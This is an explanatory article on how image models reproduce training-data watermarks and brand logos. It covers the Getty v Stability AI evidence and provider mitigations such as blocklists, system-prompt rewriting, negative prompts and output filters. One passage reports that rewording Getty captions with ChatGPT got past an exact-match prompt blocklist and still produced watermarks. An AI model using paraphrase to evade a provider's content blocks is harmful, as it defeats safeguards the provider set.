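# Output filters and system prompts against memorised watermarks, logos and signatures in image models

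## How image models learn marks, and where providers can intervene

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Sometimes the picture contains a mark that the prompt never mentioned, such as the grey banner of a stock-photo agency, a company logo on a laptop lid, or a scrawl in the corner that looks like a painter's signature. Such marks were common in the model's training pictures. Companies that offer image generation as a service often respond without changing the model. They refuse some prompts, instruct the system to leave marks out, reword the user's request, or inspect finished pictures and withhold some. Here, "mark" means something a viewer can see. It excludes the invisible provenance watermarks that providers embed on purpose to label pictures as AI-made, such as SynthID, which OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes.

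### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion, which its developers released openly in 2022 and which researchers could therefore examine closely, is a diffusion model. Training such a model means damaging pictures and having a neural network repair them. For each training picture x, the training program picks a step t at random, draws a sheet of random noise ε, and blends the two. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the blend as

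x′ = √a_t · x + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where a_t is 1 at step zero, with the picture intact, and 0 at the last step, with only noise left. The network receives the damaged picture, the step number and the picture's caption, and estimates the noise. Training then adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, 890 million of them in Stable Diffusion) to shrink the squared difference between the estimate and the noise that the program really added.

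To generate a picture, the program works in reverse, starting from pure noise. It has the network estimate the noise, removes part of it, and repeats until a clean picture remains. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which saves computation. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which the network receives at every step. These numbers matter most at the start, because the input is then almost all noise and provides little other information.

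The estimate that minimises the squared difference is an average over all the training pictures that could lie under the noise, given the caption. Suppose a third of the pictures with a certain kind of caption had a grey banner. The average then includes the banner, and as the noise clears, the process settles on a picture with or without it. In principle, a perfectly trained model would put the banner on about a third of its pictures for such prompts, because training rewards matching the training pictures, including their unwanted marks.

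### How a mark attaches to words

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) describes how bots collected pairs of images and captions from the web for LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset kept only pairs whose caption scored as a good match for the image. Web captions mostly describe the scene and leave out the watermark. The model therefore has no specific word to associate with the watermark, so it associates it with whatever the captions of watermarked images have in common.

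In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in a small experiment. They took SDXL, a later Stable Diffusion model, and trained it further on pictures that showed the same toy in various places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then gave the model plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene", the toy appeared in all the resulting pictures. The effect is weaker with web-sized training sets because they are far more mixed, but the experiment shows that a model can reproduce a repeated pattern even if the captions never name it.

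In ordinary training data, a mark is usually concentrated in images with certain captions. The model learns this association, so its weights hold a tendency to produce the mark when a prompt resembles those captions. *CIDER* (2025), a proposal for reducing brand bias, gives the example of the word "laptop" and the Apple logo. The word does not imply a particular brand, and *CIDER* classes the link as a spurious correlation.

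### Two kinds of memorisation

Memorisation means that a model retains a specific image or recurring pattern closely enough to reproduce it, and regurgitation means that this content appears in an output. Models memorise whole photographs and watermarks alone in different ways. The technical experts on both sides agreed on this difference when Getty Images, the stock-photo agency, sued Stability AI, the company that released most versions of Stable Diffusion. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) includes their statement. A model memorises an entire watermarked picture if that picture recurs many times in the training data. To reproduce the watermark alone, the model probably needs to have trained on a varied set of pictures that all carry it.

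The experts added that anyone who knows a duplicated picture's caption has a good chance of getting the model to reproduce the picture. A watermark that appeared on thousands of different pictures has thousands of captions, so it is much less clear which prompt will reproduce it.

The classic evidence that image models can memorise whole pictures dates from January 2023. Nicholas Carlini, Milad Nasr and colleagues picked the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 new pictures from each caption, 175 million in all. Two runs with different starting noise usually give different pictures, so the researchers looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 results were nearly identical, and compared the best candidates with the originals. A pixel-by-pixel distance test confirmed 94 copies, and inspection by eye added another 13. They repeated this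 on Imagen, a larger Google model, with only the 1,000 most duplicated prompts, and recovered 23 copies.

Duplication explained much of this memorisation. Most of the pictures recovered from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. That figure probably overstates how many copies are needed for memorisation, because the search covered only duplicated pictures. Three pictures recovered from Imagen occurred only once in its training set.

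Logos and posters made up 14% of the training pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion, or about fifteen. These were copies of whole pictures that happened to show a logo. The study did not look for logos in newly invented pictures, such as one of a laptop, and its test would have missed them because it compares entire pictures. For the same reason, the study did not count the recognisable Obama produced by the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", which matched no single training photograph. The low rate, about a hundred copies from 350,000 captions, therefore covers only one strict kind of memorisation, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how often marks appear.

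Webster found an in-between case, which he called template verbatims. Some online shops publish the same photograph of a room many times with a different carpet each time, and the model reproduces the room but generates a new carpet. He extracted 71 exact copies and 45 templates from the first version of Stable Diffusion, but only 4 exact copies and 21 templates from version 2, whose developers had removed duplicates before training. Their check compared whole pictures, so it missed rooms that differed only in the carpet. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested version 2 again with prompts of this sort, mostly from one flooring company. Of 1,576 generated pictures, 1,184 closely resembled some picture on the list of candidates, but only 40 resembled the one paired with their caption.

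A watermark is an extreme case of this. Only a small banner stays the same from image to image, so there are hardly any duplicates to remove.

Evidence suggests that newer image models reproduce brands more often than older ones. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) generated pictures from two sets of prompts, one that named a brand and one that only described the kind of product, and had a second model caption the results to see whether a brand was present. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.49 on average and SDXL 0.62, while the more recent Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX scored around 0.75. Part of that rise may occur because better models draw legible logos when a prompt names the brand, but the scores give no reason to expect marks to fade as models improve. Kasliwal, Boenisch and Dziedzic (2025) show in *Localizing and Mitigating Memorization in Image Autoregressive Models* that autoregressive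 models, which build a picture piece by piece in sequence, also memorise and leak training images, as diffusion models do.

*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), however, provides decent evidence that wholesale copying is rare in ordinary output. It flagged any generated picture that was closer to a training picture than 99% of independent human artworks are to one another. Chance alone would produce about 25 flags per model, and every model had well below that number. The result is much weaker evidence about marks, because a small logo barely changes the similarity score between two whole pictures.

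### One request through a commercial service

Suppose a user asks a service for "a laptop on a café table". Which of the following components handle the request depends on the service. Published descriptions of these components mostly cover other risks. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, reports tests on sexual, violent and political content, among other categories, but none on visible marks. But the same components apply to marks.

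A **prompt blocklist** first checks the request against a list of forbidden words or requests. OpenAI's current system instead uses a language model to check it against policy. Both methods check only what the user submitted. They work on prompts already known to cause trouble. For example, Stability AI blocked the prompts that Getty had complained about, and Getty then dropped that part of its claim. The café request contains nothing to refuse. A provider could block every mention of laptops, but that would refuse a huge number of harmless requests, and the model would still draw the logo for anyone who wrote "notebook computer" or ran a downloaded copy without the list.

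**System prompt and rewriting.** In a chat service, a language model passes the user's request to the image model. OpenAI (2025), describing the image generator in GPT-4o, calls the chat model a first line of defence because it can decline to start the generation. The chat model can also reword the request. If the provider's system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the language model reads before the user's message, includes an instruction to avoid brands, the café request might become "a plain silver laptop with a blank lid". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that also develops a basic prompt with reasoning and web searches. Rewriting can substitute words with a weaker link to the mark, but it doesn't change how the image model handles the word "laptop", and there is no picture to check at this stage.

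Some systems accept a **negative prompt**, a second text such as "logo, watermark", and push each denoising step away from images that match it. Unlike a blocklist or rewriter, this acts during generation, but it doesn't detect anything. It relies on the model's association between the word "watermark" and how watermarks look, which may be poor if captions seldom used the word. Users whose posts were put before the court in the Getty case disagreed about whether negative prompts helped.

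**Generation.** The model produces a picture from the prompt, its weights and fresh random noise. Because the noise changes, the same prompt may give a laptop with a bare lid on one run and one with an Apple logo on the next.

An **output filter** uses a detector to examine the finished picture, and the service then delivers it, withholds it or generates another. No component has access to the mark itself before this point. The filter cannot change how often the model produces a mark. Suppose a prompt gives a marked picture half the time, and the filter catches nine marked pictures in ten, never raises a false alarm, and orders a new picture after each catch. One delivered picture in eleven still has a mark, and the service generates about 1.8 pictures for each one it delivers. If the model produced a mark in only one picture in a hundred, about one delivered picture in a thousand would have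 a mark.

Real detectors raise false alarms, and at high volume even a low rate blocks many acceptable images. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's services. At that volume, a 1% false alarm rate would withhold about 40 million acceptable images every week.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these components kept a logo out of an image, because the result looks the same. *What's Pulling the Strings?* (2025) tested a range of image models on everyday objects and found that nearly all of them put Apple logos on some laptops. DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model that the public could use only through services, produced none. Its weights may lack the association between laptops and the logo, a rewriter may have removed it from the prompt, or a filter may have caught the pictures.

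### Fixes that change the model

A training-data filter removes marked pictures before training, so the network has fewer chances to learn the association. This addresses the cause, but it also depends on a detector, and the experts in the Getty case agreed that even the best watermark filter leaves some marked pictures in the set. Removing duplicates helps mainly with whole pictures, and sometimes not by much. When Nasr and colleagues deleted 5,275 near-duplicates from a collection of 50,000 small images and retrained a model, the number of copies they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a stronger effect on larger training sets. Both steps also have to happen before training, and *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) points out that many developers build on a model that someone else has already trained and have no say over its data.

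Concept erasure edits a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Unlike a blocklist or an output filter, the edit stays with the model when somebody downloads it. However, the developer has to specify what to erase, and research has focused on two targets. *Finding DoRI* (2025) distinguishes work on memorised training images from work on unlearning concepts. A stray watermark fits neither category well, because it isn't a single training image and the prompts that produce it don't name it.

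## Stable Diffusion and the Getty and iStock watermarks

The best publicly documented stray watermarks are those of Getty Images and iStock, a stock-photo site in the same group. Both put a translucent grey banner with their name across every picture on their websites, and customers must buy a licence to get a clean copy. Stable Diffusion learned to generate both banners. Getty sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, and by the trial in June 2025 each side had hired an expert, run experiments and handed over documents, including Stability's internal chats. Joanna Smith, the High Court judge, examined this evidence for each version of the model in her judgment of 4 November 2025.

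The judgment is unusually informative because companies rarely let outsiders read what their staff wrote about a defect. But for each version of the model, Getty only had to prove that at least one user in the UK had probably received a picture with a Getty banner, and likewise for iStock. The case therefore did not establish how often this happened.

Versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion came out together in August 2022, followed by version 2.0 in November and 2.1 in December. SD XL (called SDXL above) came out in stages during 2023, and version 1.6 in November 2023. Despite its number, version 1.6 uses SD XL's architecture, and Stability seems to have offered it only through its own online services.

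### Why the banner appears

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley, gave expert evidence for Getty. Thomas Brox of the University of Freiburg, who helped create the type of network at the core of Stable Diffusion, gave expert evidence for Stability. They largely agreed, and both told the High Court of Justice that the model produces the watermark because it was trained on pictures that had it. The chance of the watermark appearing depends at least on how common it was in the training data and on the prompt, with some prompts producing it often and others hardly ever.

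The watermark was common in the training data. Stability admitted that LAION-2B-en, one of the datasets used to train the model, lists about 12.3 million pictures from Getty's websites. A model can memorise a whole photograph from a few hundred or a few thousand copies, though the experts could not say whether a watermark takes a similar number.

It is hard to predict which prompts will trigger the watermark because the captions on Getty's pictures varied so much. To find out, a researcher would have to test an enormous range of prompts, each many times. Brox had listed some features of a prompt that he thought would make a watermark more likely, but he accepted in cross-examination that real users' prompts with none of those features had produced watermarks. One was "photo of two girls hugging", and another asked for a Japanese temple garden with cherry blossom.

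Some triggers make sense in hindsight because they match what each company sells. iStock sells vector illustrations, and prompts containing "vector art" produced iStock banners. Getty sells news photographs, and prompts containing "news photo" produced Getty banners. Two girls hugging is harder to explain as a trigger because, although it is a typical stock-photo subject, so are sunsets, handshakes and most other things people ask for.

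### How often people saw it

Bill Cusick, a prompt engineer at Stability, gave the earliest figure in July 2022, before the first release, when he told colleagues that watermarks were still showing up in architectural renders, maybe once in every 20 to 25. A month later a user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon-capture equipment and got four pictures, one with a clear iStock banner and another that seemed to have one. In September someone reported through Hugging Face, which hosted the model, that any prompt containing "vector art" very frequently produced repeated iStock marks. That report reached Stability's chief executive. On 1 October another user wrote to Getty about a prompt that put an iStock watermark on well over half of the pictures, and asked whether it was legal to use them.

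Users of version 2.1 made similar reports about the Getty banner. The user who wanted a temple garden found something like Getty's grey stamp on half of the results. Someone else, whose version of the model is unknown, wanted a drawing of the northern lights and kept getting night-time photographs with Getty watermarks. The banner seems to have appeared along with the look of a stock photograph.

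These figures range from about 4% to over 50%, and they can all be right, because each describes one kind of prompt rather than an average over everything people asked for. They also come mostly from people who had something to complain about, since a user who never sees a watermark has little reason to post about it. One Reddit user did say that he had made a ridiculous number of pictures without seeing anything like it, but he also said that he avoided the default models and anything resembling a stock image. Cusick's estimate is the most useful because he was looking at a whole category of pictures, marked and unmarked, though it was an impression in a chat message and he gave no tally.

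### Filtering the training data

The developers apparently did nothing about watermarks in the training data for version 1.1. For version 1.2, they used a detector to estimate the probability that each picture had a watermark, and dropped those that scored above 0.5.

Watermarks persisted in versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Brox could not tell the High Court of Justice whether the threshold was strict or how many watermarked pictures got past it, but a threshold of this sort is bound to let some through. A picture that scores 0.4 stays in the training set, and if the detector's estimates are accurate, four in ten such pictures have a watermark. Even a filter that removed 99% of those 12.3 million Getty pictures would leave about 123,000, which is plenty for a model to learn from.

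A second likely reason for the persistence is that version 1.2 continued training from an earlier checkpoint, whose weights probably already held the association before the filter was applied. Further training on cleaner pictures may weaken the association but is not guaranteed to remove it.

Version 2.0 avoided that problem because Stability trained it from scratch on a new dataset with a new text encoder. The judge accepted that Stability had tried to filter watermarks out of this data as well. Getty banners still appeared, and one Reddit user called them a common problem with the 2.x versions. However, Getty produced no example of an iStock banner from version 2.0 or 2.1, and "vector art" no longer appears among the prompts that produced watermarks. The filter may have been better at detecting iStock's banner, or the new text encoder may have broken the link between the banner and that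 phrase, but neither side ran a test that could distinguish these explanations.

Removing Getty's own web pages from the training data would not have been enough either. When a watermark appeared during the development of SD XL, a staff member called it a fluke, saying the team had already removed Getty's pictures, and blamed people who copy them to Pinterest. A blocklist of websites misses such copies, so the developer still needs a detector that examines the pictures themselves, and such detectors make mistakes.

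### Negative prompts and the "watermark killer"

Users who could not retrain the model tried to remove the watermark with negative prompts. One wrote that "watermark" or "text" usually made it go away. The temple-garden user tried "text" and still got what he called a ghost proof stamp. A third complained of "awful lots of watermarks" even with the word in the negative prompt. Nobody reported counts with and without the negative prompt, so these posts show that the method sometimes fails but not how much it helps.

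Naming a style in the prompt seemed to help some people. One user repeated the carbon-capture prompt with the words "trending on ArtStation", a site where digital artists show their work, and saw the iStock logo on only one picture. Another thought that watermarks appeared mostly when the prompt named no style. These are only two people's impressions, but they fit the idea of a learned association, since naming an art site moves the prompt away from the captions of stock pictures.

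Stability staff had something they called the "watermark killer". We know about it from a chat on 10 March 2023, while SD XL was in training. An engineer named Conner Ruhl complained that he was constantly seeing watermarks and furniture in the model's pictures, and Scott Detweiler thought the random furniture was somehow related to the watermark killer.

Nobody explained in court what the watermark killer was, so the judge had to infer that it was a filter or some additional function meant to stop the model from generating watermarks. Another chat, from February, mentions "watermark conditioning", which presumably means giving the model information about watermarks during training so that it learns to omit them on request. This may or may not be the same thing. If Detweiler was right, an attempt to suppress watermarks put a different unwanted object into unrelated pictures, but the evidence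 for this is one employee's guess about a tool that we cannot identify.

### Cleaner data before SD XL

Stability's staff discussed whether watermarks should block the launch of SD XL, and Ruhl predicted that users would criticise the company harshly over that issue alone. A participant in the February chat wrote that a model still generated clearly visible watermarks, which was to be expected because half of the data contained them. In March, Joe Penna found that the alpha version of SD XL was making a watermark "every other generation". If both were talking about the same training data, which is likely but not certain, the model was producing watermarks at about the rate they appeared in that data.

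The staff responded mainly by working on the training data. They wrote in one message that a colleague was training a better watermark detector, and in another that the team was "dewatermarking". Someone suggested resuming training from an earlier checkpoint, a saved state of the partly trained model, with a cleaned version of LAION. Penna reported that he had not yet seen any watermarks from the beta version.

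Getty's staff and lawyers searched Discord, Twitter and Reddit for watermarked pictures from SD XL and version 1.6 and found none from ordinary users. Getty argued that this proved little, because people who get a watermark assume it is normal and throw the picture away. The judge agreed that most people would, but users had posted on Reddit about watermarks from earlier versions, and she found it striking that such posts had stopped. She inferred that the new filter had been good enough to keep watermarks out of real use, except with contrived prompts.

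I would put it slightly more cautiously, as Brox did.

 

He could only assume that the filtering had improved, because Stability never published how it filtered the data for SD XL. The model also had a new architecture and a second text encoder, and either change might have affected the watermark. Still, the contrast between the alpha and beta versions within a few weeks suggests that the data made the difference. Filtering the data has the best evidence of all the fixes in this case. It also works in more situations than the others, since a model that has not learned the watermark will leave it out even for prompts nobody tested and on computers the provider doesn't control.

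### Blocking the prompts in evidence

Besides its complaint about watermarks, Getty originally claimed that some of the model's pictures infringed copyright in its photographs, and it gave the court examples with the prompts that had produced them. Stability blocked those prompts. Shortly before closing submissions, Getty dropped this claim, accepting that the block had given it most of what it could have won.

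That may have been a sensible way to end an argument about particular examples, but it doesn't show how the model responds to other prompts. The watermark experiments suggest how a block could fail. Farid had ChatGPT reword captions from Getty's website, and the reworded captions still produced watermarks. Brox did not expect the rewording to make any real difference, because the concepts in the text are what matter. A blocklist that matches exact wording would therefore stop the original caption but not the paraphrase. The judge did not describe how Stability's block works, so it may well be broader.

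Kate Hodesdon, an engineer at Stability, told the High Court of Justice that the company's own services filter both prompts and images. Software checks each prompt before generation and scans it for celebrity names, which it modifies where necessary. Other filters check the finished picture and return an error message if they find harmful content or anything else that Stability does not want to deliver. She did not mention a filter for watermarks. She called the model itself "just a sub-component" of this pipeline, and people who download the model do not get the rest of the pipeline.

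Apolinário Passos, who worked at Hugging Face, had predicted this problem two weeks before the public release. He pointed out that someone could use the open model to generate horrible images that the service would have filtered, and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He suggested giving the model and the service different names, but they kept the same one.

### What the experiments could measure

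Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm, ran Getty's watermark experiments with Farid. She used captions copied from Getty's website, ChatGPT's rewordings of them, prompts loosely modelled on them, and short prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art". She accepted in cross-examination that her only interest was in getting watermarks, and that she would keep using a prompt that produced ugly or absurd pictures as long as it also produced watermarks.

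She got them from every version she tested up to 2.1. With SD XL and version 1.6, about 2,600 attempts produced none. Separate tests, which Getty had run for its copyright claim, produced four, so the later models could still reproduce the watermark, although it had become hard to find. SD XL put a distorted Getty watermark on a picture of the actor Donald Glover, and version 1.6 put one on three pictures of the Gabba, a stadium in Brisbane. Two of the four prompts were exact Getty captions, one was a reworded caption, and the last contained the words "Getty Images stock photo".

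Brox called these experiments a "proof of existence", and Farid agreed that they could not give a probability. They show that at least one prompt produces the watermark. Estimating a rate would require knowing how often people type such prompts, and the evidence suggested that they seldom type Getty captions. Getty searched 470,000 prompts that customers had typed into its own image generator and found 690 that matched at least five words of a caption. In a sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion users, only one matched, "a flower in the middle of the desert", which anyone might write. The judge therefore disregarded the results from captions and imitations of them, but kept those from "news photo" and "vector art" because real users had used both phrases.

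Stability drew 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had given to early versions of Stable Diffusion. It used them to generate 4,000 pictures with each of four models (versions 1.4, 2.1, SD XL and 1.6) and found no watermarks. In a second test, it used 525 of the matching prompts from Getty's generator to make about 2,100 pictures with each model. It again found no watermarks, with one possible exception that Farid spotted.

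This looks more like a measurement, since the prompts in the first test came from real use. But Stability's own test found no watermarks in version 1.4, even though the company conceded that watermarks from the 1.x versions were "non-trivial". Because the test missed a known problem in an old model, finding nothing in a newer one is only weak evidence that the problem is gone.

The sample was too small to rule out a low rate of watermarks. If one picture in 2,000 had a watermark, 4,000 independent pictures would still contain none about one time in seven. These pictures were not independent, because they came from only 1,000 prompts and watermarks cluster on particular prompts. A rate of one in 2,000 would matter in practice, because an article in evidence put the output of Stability's official channels at 2 million pictures a day, which would mean 1,000 watermarked pictures daily.

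The sample was probably skewed as well, since both experts thought that DiffusionDB leaned towards artists, whose prompts are less likely to resemble stock photograph captions. They agreed that Stability's test probably underestimated the general frequency of watermarks and that Getty's prompts probably overestimated it, which leaves a very wide range for the true figure. Even a precise average would be of limited use to an illustrator who regularly uses "vector art" in prompts.

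Stability held over 243 million pictures that users had made through DreamStudio, its image-generation website. Its lawyers said that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storing them would be incredibly expensive, and Getty did not press for them. The judge remarked that Getty could have analysed or sampled such data. We could have learned more about how often watermarks appeared from a random sample of even 100,000 pictures than from all the experiments in the case.

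### Who was responsible, and for which versions

Stability argued that users control what the model produces because they write the prompts. The judge rejected this. Nobody in the case thought that users wanted watermarks, and the prompts at issue did not ask for them. Stability had chosen the training data and the filters for version 2.0 onwards, and had put the earlier versions on its own services. In the judge's view, only Stability had any meaningful control over whether a watermark appeared. When Getty's barrister suggested to Brox that the watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove Getty's pictures from the data, Brox said that was his guess too.

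The one large exception was downloads of versions 1.1 to 1.4 from the web pages of CompVis, the university research group behind the original model. Stability had paid for the computing power and announced the release, but the judge held that it was liable for those versions only when people used them through Stability's own services, not when they downloaded them from CompVis.

The table compares the test results with the findings of the High Court of Justice. The second column gives the number of watermarked pictures from Getty's watermark experiments that Getty relied on. These counts cannot be read as rates, because the number of attempts is unknown for the early versions.

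| Version | Getty's watermark experiments | Stability's random prompts | Watermarks in real UK use | Trade mark infringement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.4 | 57 pictures | None in 4,000 (version 1.4 only) | Getty and iStock | iStock, through Stability's services only |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | 38 pictures | None in 4,000 (version 2.1 only) | Getty | Getty |
| SD XL | None | None in 4,000 | Not proved | None |
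| 1.6 | None | None in 4,000 | Not proved | None |

A watermark that appeared in real use did not automatically infringe a trade mark. The model generates the banner afresh each time, often with garbled letters, and the judge thought a "splodge" was unlikely to support a claim. Getty won on three example pictures. Two had iStock watermarks that she treated as identical to the registered mark. The third, a picture of the temple gardens, had a Getty watermark similar enough to the registered mark that a significant proportion of users might think Getty was connected with the picture. She dismissed a further claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of Getty's brands, and described her findings of infringement as "both historic and extremely limited in scope".

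In December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against those findings because she saw no real prospect of success, according to Taylor Wessing's *Getty Images v Stability AI granted permission to appeal secondary infringement claim* (2026). Getty had asked for a penal notice, which warns that breaching a court order can be punished as contempt, but Smith, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, considered it unnecessary.

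She did allow Getty to appeal on copyright. Getty argues that the model itself is an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability imported it into the UK or distributed it there (Popple and Acton, 2026). The judge had dismissed this claim because the model does not store the photographs. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December. The appeal does not cover the trade mark findings.

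## Telling a model to leave logos out

An image model prompted for "a girl holding a laptop" often puts an Apple logo on the lid, and one prompted for basketball sneakers may well draw Nikes. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) treated brands that appeared without being named in the prompt as a sign of bias, and newer models draw them more often and more legibly. Telling the model to leave the logo out is the easiest fix to try, since anyone can do it with any model and a provider can add the instruction to every request, but it has very little effect on most of the models that researchers have tested, and for some products it makes logos more common.

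### Which products get logos

*What's Pulling the Strings?* gives the most detailed counts. The researchers wrote short prompts for 30 everyday products, generated 160 pictures per prompt with each of five open models and 20 with each of four commercial ones, and checked them for logos by eye. None of the open models put a clear logo on some products, such as fries and energy drinks. For other products, the rate varied widely between models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 put a clear logo on 0.6% of its laptops, while Midjourney, a commercial service, did so on 85%. For cola, the rate ranged from zero in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 74% in Stable Diffusion 3.

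For nearly every product that appeared with logos, one brand accounted for more than 73% of them, often far out of proportion to its market share. Commercial interest doesn't seem to explain which brand appears most. TongYiWangXiang, a Chinese service, tended to generate Teslas even though its parent company was an early investor in a rival, Xiaopeng Motors.

The researchers also showed that such an association needs little data. They collected 125 pictures of Pepsi, changed "pepsi cola" to "cola" in the captions, and duplicated the pictures to make 500. They then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on these and 100,000 ordinary pictures. After four passes through the data, 3.4% of the pictures it generated had a clear Pepsi logo, and after ten passes 54.8% did. A training-data filter that looks for mismatched captions would miss the Pepsi pictures, because "cola" describes them accurately.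 ConceptLens, the paper's detection tool, failed to catch such pictures for this reason.

### Two kinds of instruction

A user can write "no logo" in the prompt, which requires the model to interpret the "no". If the system has a separate field for a negative prompt, the user can instead enter just "logo" there. The model then doesn't need to interpret negation, because the software applies it as a subtraction.

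To see how, start with ordinary guidance. At each denoising step the network makes two estimates of the noise, one for the prompt p and one for an empty prompt ∅, and the software combines them:

ε̂ = ε(∅) + s · (ε(p) − ε(∅))

The difference in brackets is what the prompt contributes. The guidance scale s is usually above 1, which exaggerates that contribution and makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. Users later discovered that they could replace the empty prompt with a description of something they didn't want, a practice that *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* (2024) traces to a 2023 finding by Woolf. With a negative prompt n, the formula becomes

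ε̂ = ε(n) + s · (ε(p) − ε(n)) = s · ε(p) − (s − 1) · ε(n)

At s = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the software takes 7.5 times the estimate for "laptop" and subtracts 6.5 times the estimate for "logo". Each step therefore moves the picture towards laptops and away from logos. *VSF* (2025) gives the same formula for flow-matching models, a newer type in which the network predicts a velocity instead of the noise.

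The formula also suggests several ways for a negative prompt to fail. Some fast models run at s = 1, where the negative term vanishes and the negative prompt has no effect. The model may associate "logo" with bold emblems on a white background rather than a small apple on a laptop lid. If the estimate for "logo" also contains things the user wanted, such as clean product photography, the software pushes the picture away from those too.

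*Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) points out that this formula uses the negative prompt twice, as the starting point and as the term subtracted. If the negative prompt is empty, the starting point is a typical picture with no particular subject. If it is "logo", the formula starts from a picture of a logo, and the remaining terms have to more than cancel it.

Google recommends using the separate negative prompt field for its Imagen models. Google Cloud's *Omit content using a negative prompt* warns that the model may add people to an image when the main prompt mentions them, even if the prompt says to leave them out. For an empty street, it suggests the prompt "a rainy city street at night" with "people" as the negative prompt.

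### Why "no logo" can act like "logo"

The text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion came from CLIP, which was trained to match web pictures with their captions. Captions seldom mention what a picture lacks, so a caption containing the word "logo" usually belongs to a picture with a logo. Training on such captions therefore does little to make the encoder represent "no logo" very differently from "logo". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models of this family did about as well as chance on captions containing a negation.

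Their own benchmark tests eleven model configurations on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The models got 85.0% of pictures right when the prompt asked for a colour, but only 31.3% when it ruled the colour out. That is a low score, since a cup of any other colour would have passed. A model that ignored the phrase "non-red" would probably have done better. Across the whole benchmark, the most common failure, at 41.5% of the total, was a picture that showed what the prompt had forbidden.

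The encoder probably isn't the only problem. Elfatairy and colleagues tried Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a replacement encoder trained to handle negation, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance scales, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, they plausibly suggest that representing "not red" differently from "red" helps only if the image network can use the difference. Qwen-Image, which uses a full language model as its text encoder, also scored much lower on negated statements (35.2%) than on positive ones (67.5%).

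The largest test of this kind, *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026), covers negated prompts in general, though it gives a logo-free product shot as an example of what can go wrong. The researchers paired each prompt with a negated version, for example a rural road with an ambulance and the same road without one. Human raters still saw what the prompt had excluded in 87.3% of the pictures that two recent open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, made from negated prompts.

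Gautam and colleagues also used an automatic score, which measures how much more strongly a thing appears under the positive prompt than under the negated one. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored negation would score 0. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027. These scores may be too low, because the detection software sometimes gives similar scores to pictures with and without the forbidden thing. The human raters did not judge GPT-Image-1.5, so we don't know how large its advantage would look to a person.

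OpenAI's *image generation* guide tells users to say so directly if they do not want extra text or logos. That may be reasonable for OpenAI's models, because GPT-Image-1.5 did better than the open models and OpenAI has since released newer ones, which its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers. For Gemini, by contrast, Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation best practices* recommends describing the scene positively. It suggests replacing "no cars" with "an empty, deserted street with no signs of traffic", although the replacement also contains a negation.

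### Three tests with brands

Three studies have tested such instructions on brands, and their results seem at first to conflict. *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING*, from December 2025, found almost no effect. *What's Pulling the Strings?* found that the instruction can backfire. *CIDER*, from September 2025, found a modest improvement.

All three studies put the instruction in the prompt itself. *CIDER* appended keywords such as "no logo", though it calls this "negative prompting". *What's Pulling the Strings?* added "without brand", and the first version of the UNBRANDING paper gives the added phrase as "do not generate brand". None of them measured the effect of entering "logo" in the separate negative-prompt field, so the only evidence we have for that method is anecdotal, such as the accounts of Stable Diffusion users in the Getty case.

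The UNBRANDING benchmark has 1,759 prompts for 12 brands, including Apple, Nike, Coca-Cola and BMW. Some prompts name the brand, and others only hint at it, for example with "German car". A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then judges whether the brand is recognisable in the generated image. It counts both logos and trade dress, the look that identifies a brand without its logo, such as the shape of a Coca-Cola bottle or the grille of a BMW.

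Telling the model not to draw the brand lowered brand presence from 46.79% to 46.28% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 58.39% to 57.82% on SDXL, and from 74.70% to 73.22% on FLUX.1-dev. If each prompt produced one picture, the drop on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is about nine pictures out of 1,759 and could easily be chance. Scores for individual brands changed more, but some rose and others fell. In the first version of the paper, the instruction lowered Adidas's score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 0.61 to 0.54 and raised Audi's from 0.44 to 0.51.

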